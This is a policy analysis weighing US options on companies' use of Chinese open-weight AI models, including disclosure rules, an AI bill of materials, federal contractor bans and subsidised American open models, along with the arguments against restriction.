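In November the Trump administration was considering whether to require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, three people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. Officials hoped embarrassment would discourage companies from using the models, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

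Airbnb's experience suggests that public embarrassment may not stop a company from using a Chinese model. Chesky had spoken openly about Qwen for more than a year, and two House committees had investigated the company, yet it still used the model. Disclosure would probably matter more for products like Cursor, whose business customers may have their own security rules and currently have to trust the seller. It would also have to include more than the model's name, because "We use Qwen" could mean that a company sends customers' messages to Alibaba or that it runs an isolated copy in Ohio. If the threshold for disclosure were very low, DoorDash might list 25 model families without indicating which one was important.

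The committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from, along with an "AI bill of materials". This would list a product's components, and suppliers would pass it on to their customers. For Composer 2, the list would name the Kimi base and its version, and preferably describe Anysphere's later training. The next company in the chain could copy the entry into its own list, so the information would not be lost whenever someone renamed the model.

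The list would be hard to verify. A digital fingerprint can confirm that two model files are identical, but the fingerprint changes completely after any further training. Experts can often tell that two models are related by comparing their weights, but a buyer cannot do this if the seller keeps the weights private. The list's accuracy would therefore depend on suppliers' honesty and on what their own suppliers had told them. Even so, a false entry would give a buyer something definite to sue over, whereas at present a supplier can often just stay silent.

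**Contractor rules.** The committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process. They would bar the models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, as well. The federal ban would close the gap that lets an agency replace DeepSeek with Qwen. Unlike Section 889, the Huawei rule, it would let a contractor keep using Qwen for its other business.

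A broader rule modeled on Section 889 would put more pressure on large companies. It would have little effect on startups that sell nothing to the government, just as small rural carriers with few federal contracts kept buying Huawei equipment. The infrastructure proposal avoids this weakness because it applies to companies based on what they do, not who their customers are. However, a power company would first need the bill of materials to find out which models its suppliers had used.

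**Subsidised American open models.** The other three options make Chinese models less attractive, while this one would give companies a replacement. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) described the concern that companies had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees proposed an American open-weight initiative. Williams's *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) similarly warned that America's strategy of betting on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

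The United States could build on existing work. Meta, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI all publish open models, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most used models on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. But a subsidised model would have to be nearly as good and as cheap as the Chinese ones, and stay that way through a new release every few months. The money could be wasted if companies tried the model and went back to Qwen. Anyone in China could also download it, and criminals could strip its safeguards as easily as those of a Chinese model.

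An alternative is attractive because it would persuade companies whose managers care only about price. The government also paid to replace Huawei equipment, but only after carriers had installed it.

### The case against restriction, and the committees' reply

Opponents of restriction can point out that a company running Qwen on American servers keeps its data in the United States and pays Alibaba nothing. It can also study the weights and keep its copy if Alibaba changes the terms for later versions. Forcing the company to switch would raise its costs, and its customers would probably pay part of the increase. Chinese industry experts said much the same in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), and although they have an obvious interest in the matter, that does not make the cost argument wrong.

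Leading American AI companies also said they wanted Chinese models to stay available. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) questioned whether they meant it. The doubt is reasonable because developers of closed American models would gain customers from a ban. For the same reason, their support for a ban would have been weak evidence that Chinese models are dangerous.

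The committees' main reply is that running a model on American servers solves only the data problem, because a company that adopts a model also takes on whatever its developers trained into it. The committees also cited Chinese military procurement. A July 2026 tender for a cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Some of the same model families run inside large American companies. The procurement shows that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but not that the copies in America are unsafe. Keeping the models off the internet is a precaution that American companies can take too.

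Their argument about dependence is stronger. The House Homeland Security Committee quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also connected China's open AI strategy with its industrial dominance. Chinese developers are running large losses with state support, and some have begun issuing new licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

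The danger lies in later versions, because Alibaba could stop releasing Qwen's weights openly. Airbnb could keep running its present copy, but that copy would fall further behind competitors' models each month, and Airbnb could then pay Alibaba or move to another model. Moving would be easy as long as good open alternatives existed, but much harder if cheap Chinese models had by then driven most of the American ones out of the market. DoorDash's six-month estimate was for a market where other models were available.
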